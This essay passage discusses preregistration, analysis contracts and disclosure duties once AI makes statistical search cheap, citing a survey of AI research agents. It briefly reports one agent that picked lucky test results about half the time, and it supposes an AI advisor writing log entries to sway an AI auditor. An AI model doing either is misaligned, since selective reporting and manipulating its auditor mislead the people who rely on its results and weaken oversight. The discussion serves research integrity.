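Horton and colleagues argued that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that preregistration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because cost no longer limits how many versions a researcher tries. She is right about the danger, but a preregistration form alone doesn't limit the number of attempts. Someone can run 50 versions on Monday and register the best one on Tuesday. Disclosing earlier attempts is meant to prevent this, but it depends on the researcher's honesty. Vaccaro accepts that people can lie on the form but thinks a written record makes lying riskier.

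Ashton's Analysis Contract applies the same idea to companies and public bodies, which often have no registry or outside reviewer. Before using AI, the analyst writes down what the method requires of the data, checks that the data meet those requirements, and names one main analysis and the results that would make her distrust it. She must also promise to disclose every analysis she tries.

In one of Ashton's illustrations, a health insurer wants to know whether a new rule cut unnecessary scans. The first analysis finds a 3% reduction that isn't significant. The estimate rises to 5% after adding age and sex, to 7% after leaving out emergency scans, and to 9% with $p=0.01$ after keeping only continuously insured patients. The analyst reports the last figure and sincerely believes that each change was an improvement. Ashton argues that a chat with an AI model encourages this because each new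 request feels like a refinement and there is no running count of the earlier ones.

The contract would require the analyst to choose among those four versions before seeing any results. Ashton hasn't tested whether the contract changes what people report. Someone would also have to compare the final report with the plan, which few editors did for medical trials.

In practice, developers of AI research systems more often publish their code than a record of what the system did. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, surveyed 24 systems and recorded what their developers had released:

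| Released or disclosed | Systems |
|---|---|
| Code | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| Prompts | 17 of 24 (71%) |
| How the system or its developers selected the results | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 of 24 (38%) |

A random seed is a number that lets someone repeat a run with the same "random" choices, and an execution trace is a log of what the system did. Satisfying a search duty requires the trace, so the share of systems that would satisfy one may be below 38%. Ding and colleagues didn't check whether any of the released material works. A second reader coded ten of the systems from their abstracts and agreed with the first on only six about whether the developers had disclosed how they selected results, so the 67% is rough.

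Publishing traces also doesn't prevent selective reporting. The survey lists The AI Scientist v2 among the systems with public traces, and that system chose the experiment with the lucky test score about half the time. The traces let outsiders find the problem. But they cover the developers' own runs, and someone else who uses the system to write a paper can still keep the log private.

### Who reads the log, and what never enters it?

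Few people would read a record of 100 statistical models, let alone 6,000. An AI auditor can read the whole record, but it makes mistakes, and an AI advisor might learn to write entries that influence the auditor. Luo and colleagues raise this possibility for AI systems whose papers are reviewed by AI. A company may also have good reasons to keep a full log private, since the log could contain customers' records or trade secrets.

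An independent inspector could instead read the log and publish a few facts from it, such as how many analyses the system ran and what it left out of the report. Often the count alone would help a lot, as it did with the researcher who ran twenty tests of a supplement.

The inspector would need to know that the log is genuine. When Luo and colleagues planted flaws in their test projects, they edited the logs to match, which shows how easily anyone with the files can alter a log. If an outside service stored each entry as the system produced it, the advisor could not rewrite the record later.

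Even a log that nobody can alter may cover only part of the search. The user can try the question in another account, or on his own computer with a model he has downloaded, and open the logged session once he knows which analysis to ask for. The log will then be short and accurate, but it will omit the earlier attempts. This is harder to do in medical research, because a drug trial involves hospitals and patients who would notice a second one. A user can run an analysis like Miao and colleagues', which took 15 minutes and cost $1.68, without anyone else knowing.

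The log must also include the instructions the model received. In the immigration study, the two groups of agents differed only in the paragraph that stated their belief. If a furnace maker tells its shopping assistant that the company's brand is the most reliable, a log that starts with the customer's first question will omit the main reason for the advice.

### If searching costs almost nothing, does disclosure still discourage it?

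Cheap AI search weakens the objection that a duty to report bad news discourages advisors from looking for it, but only where the cost of looking was what deterred them. The drug company that would pay up to $4 per potential customer for a test, even under that duty, is unlikely to be deterred by spending a few dollars in total to re-examine its existing patient records.

However, advisors can have reason to avoid testing even when it is free. The furnace seller under a duty gained nothing on average from a free test, and in Herresthal's model one company stopped its free tests early because the regulator was watching. When search is inexpensive, such advisors can look in private first and run the official search only if they like the answer, so a duty that once would have discouraged looking may now encourage people to look off the record.

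The receiver's position changes more, because if a check costs $2 and takes 15 minutes, she can reasonably assume the advisor has run it. His silence then becomes more suspicious, as it did when the furnace salesman was more likely to have a test report. Fa and Culjak make a similar point about research. Scientists could once say they had no time to try to refute their own results, but an agent can now attempt it at almost no cost, so a paper without such attempts is harder to excuse.

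A buyer who has a furnace's fuel records can also run the check herself by having several agents analyse them, and the seller then gains little by not looking. This makes a duty to hand over the data more valuable relative to a duty to describe the search, at least for receivers who know what to ask the agents.

This applies only to evidence already collected. Fa and Culjak stress that further analysis of the same data can't replace a new experiment, and new experiments still cost money. An agent can go through a manufacturer's repair records in minutes, but if nobody has run the heat exchanger through eight winters, the records won't show whether it cracks. A manufacturer that would have to publish the result still has the same reason not to run that test.
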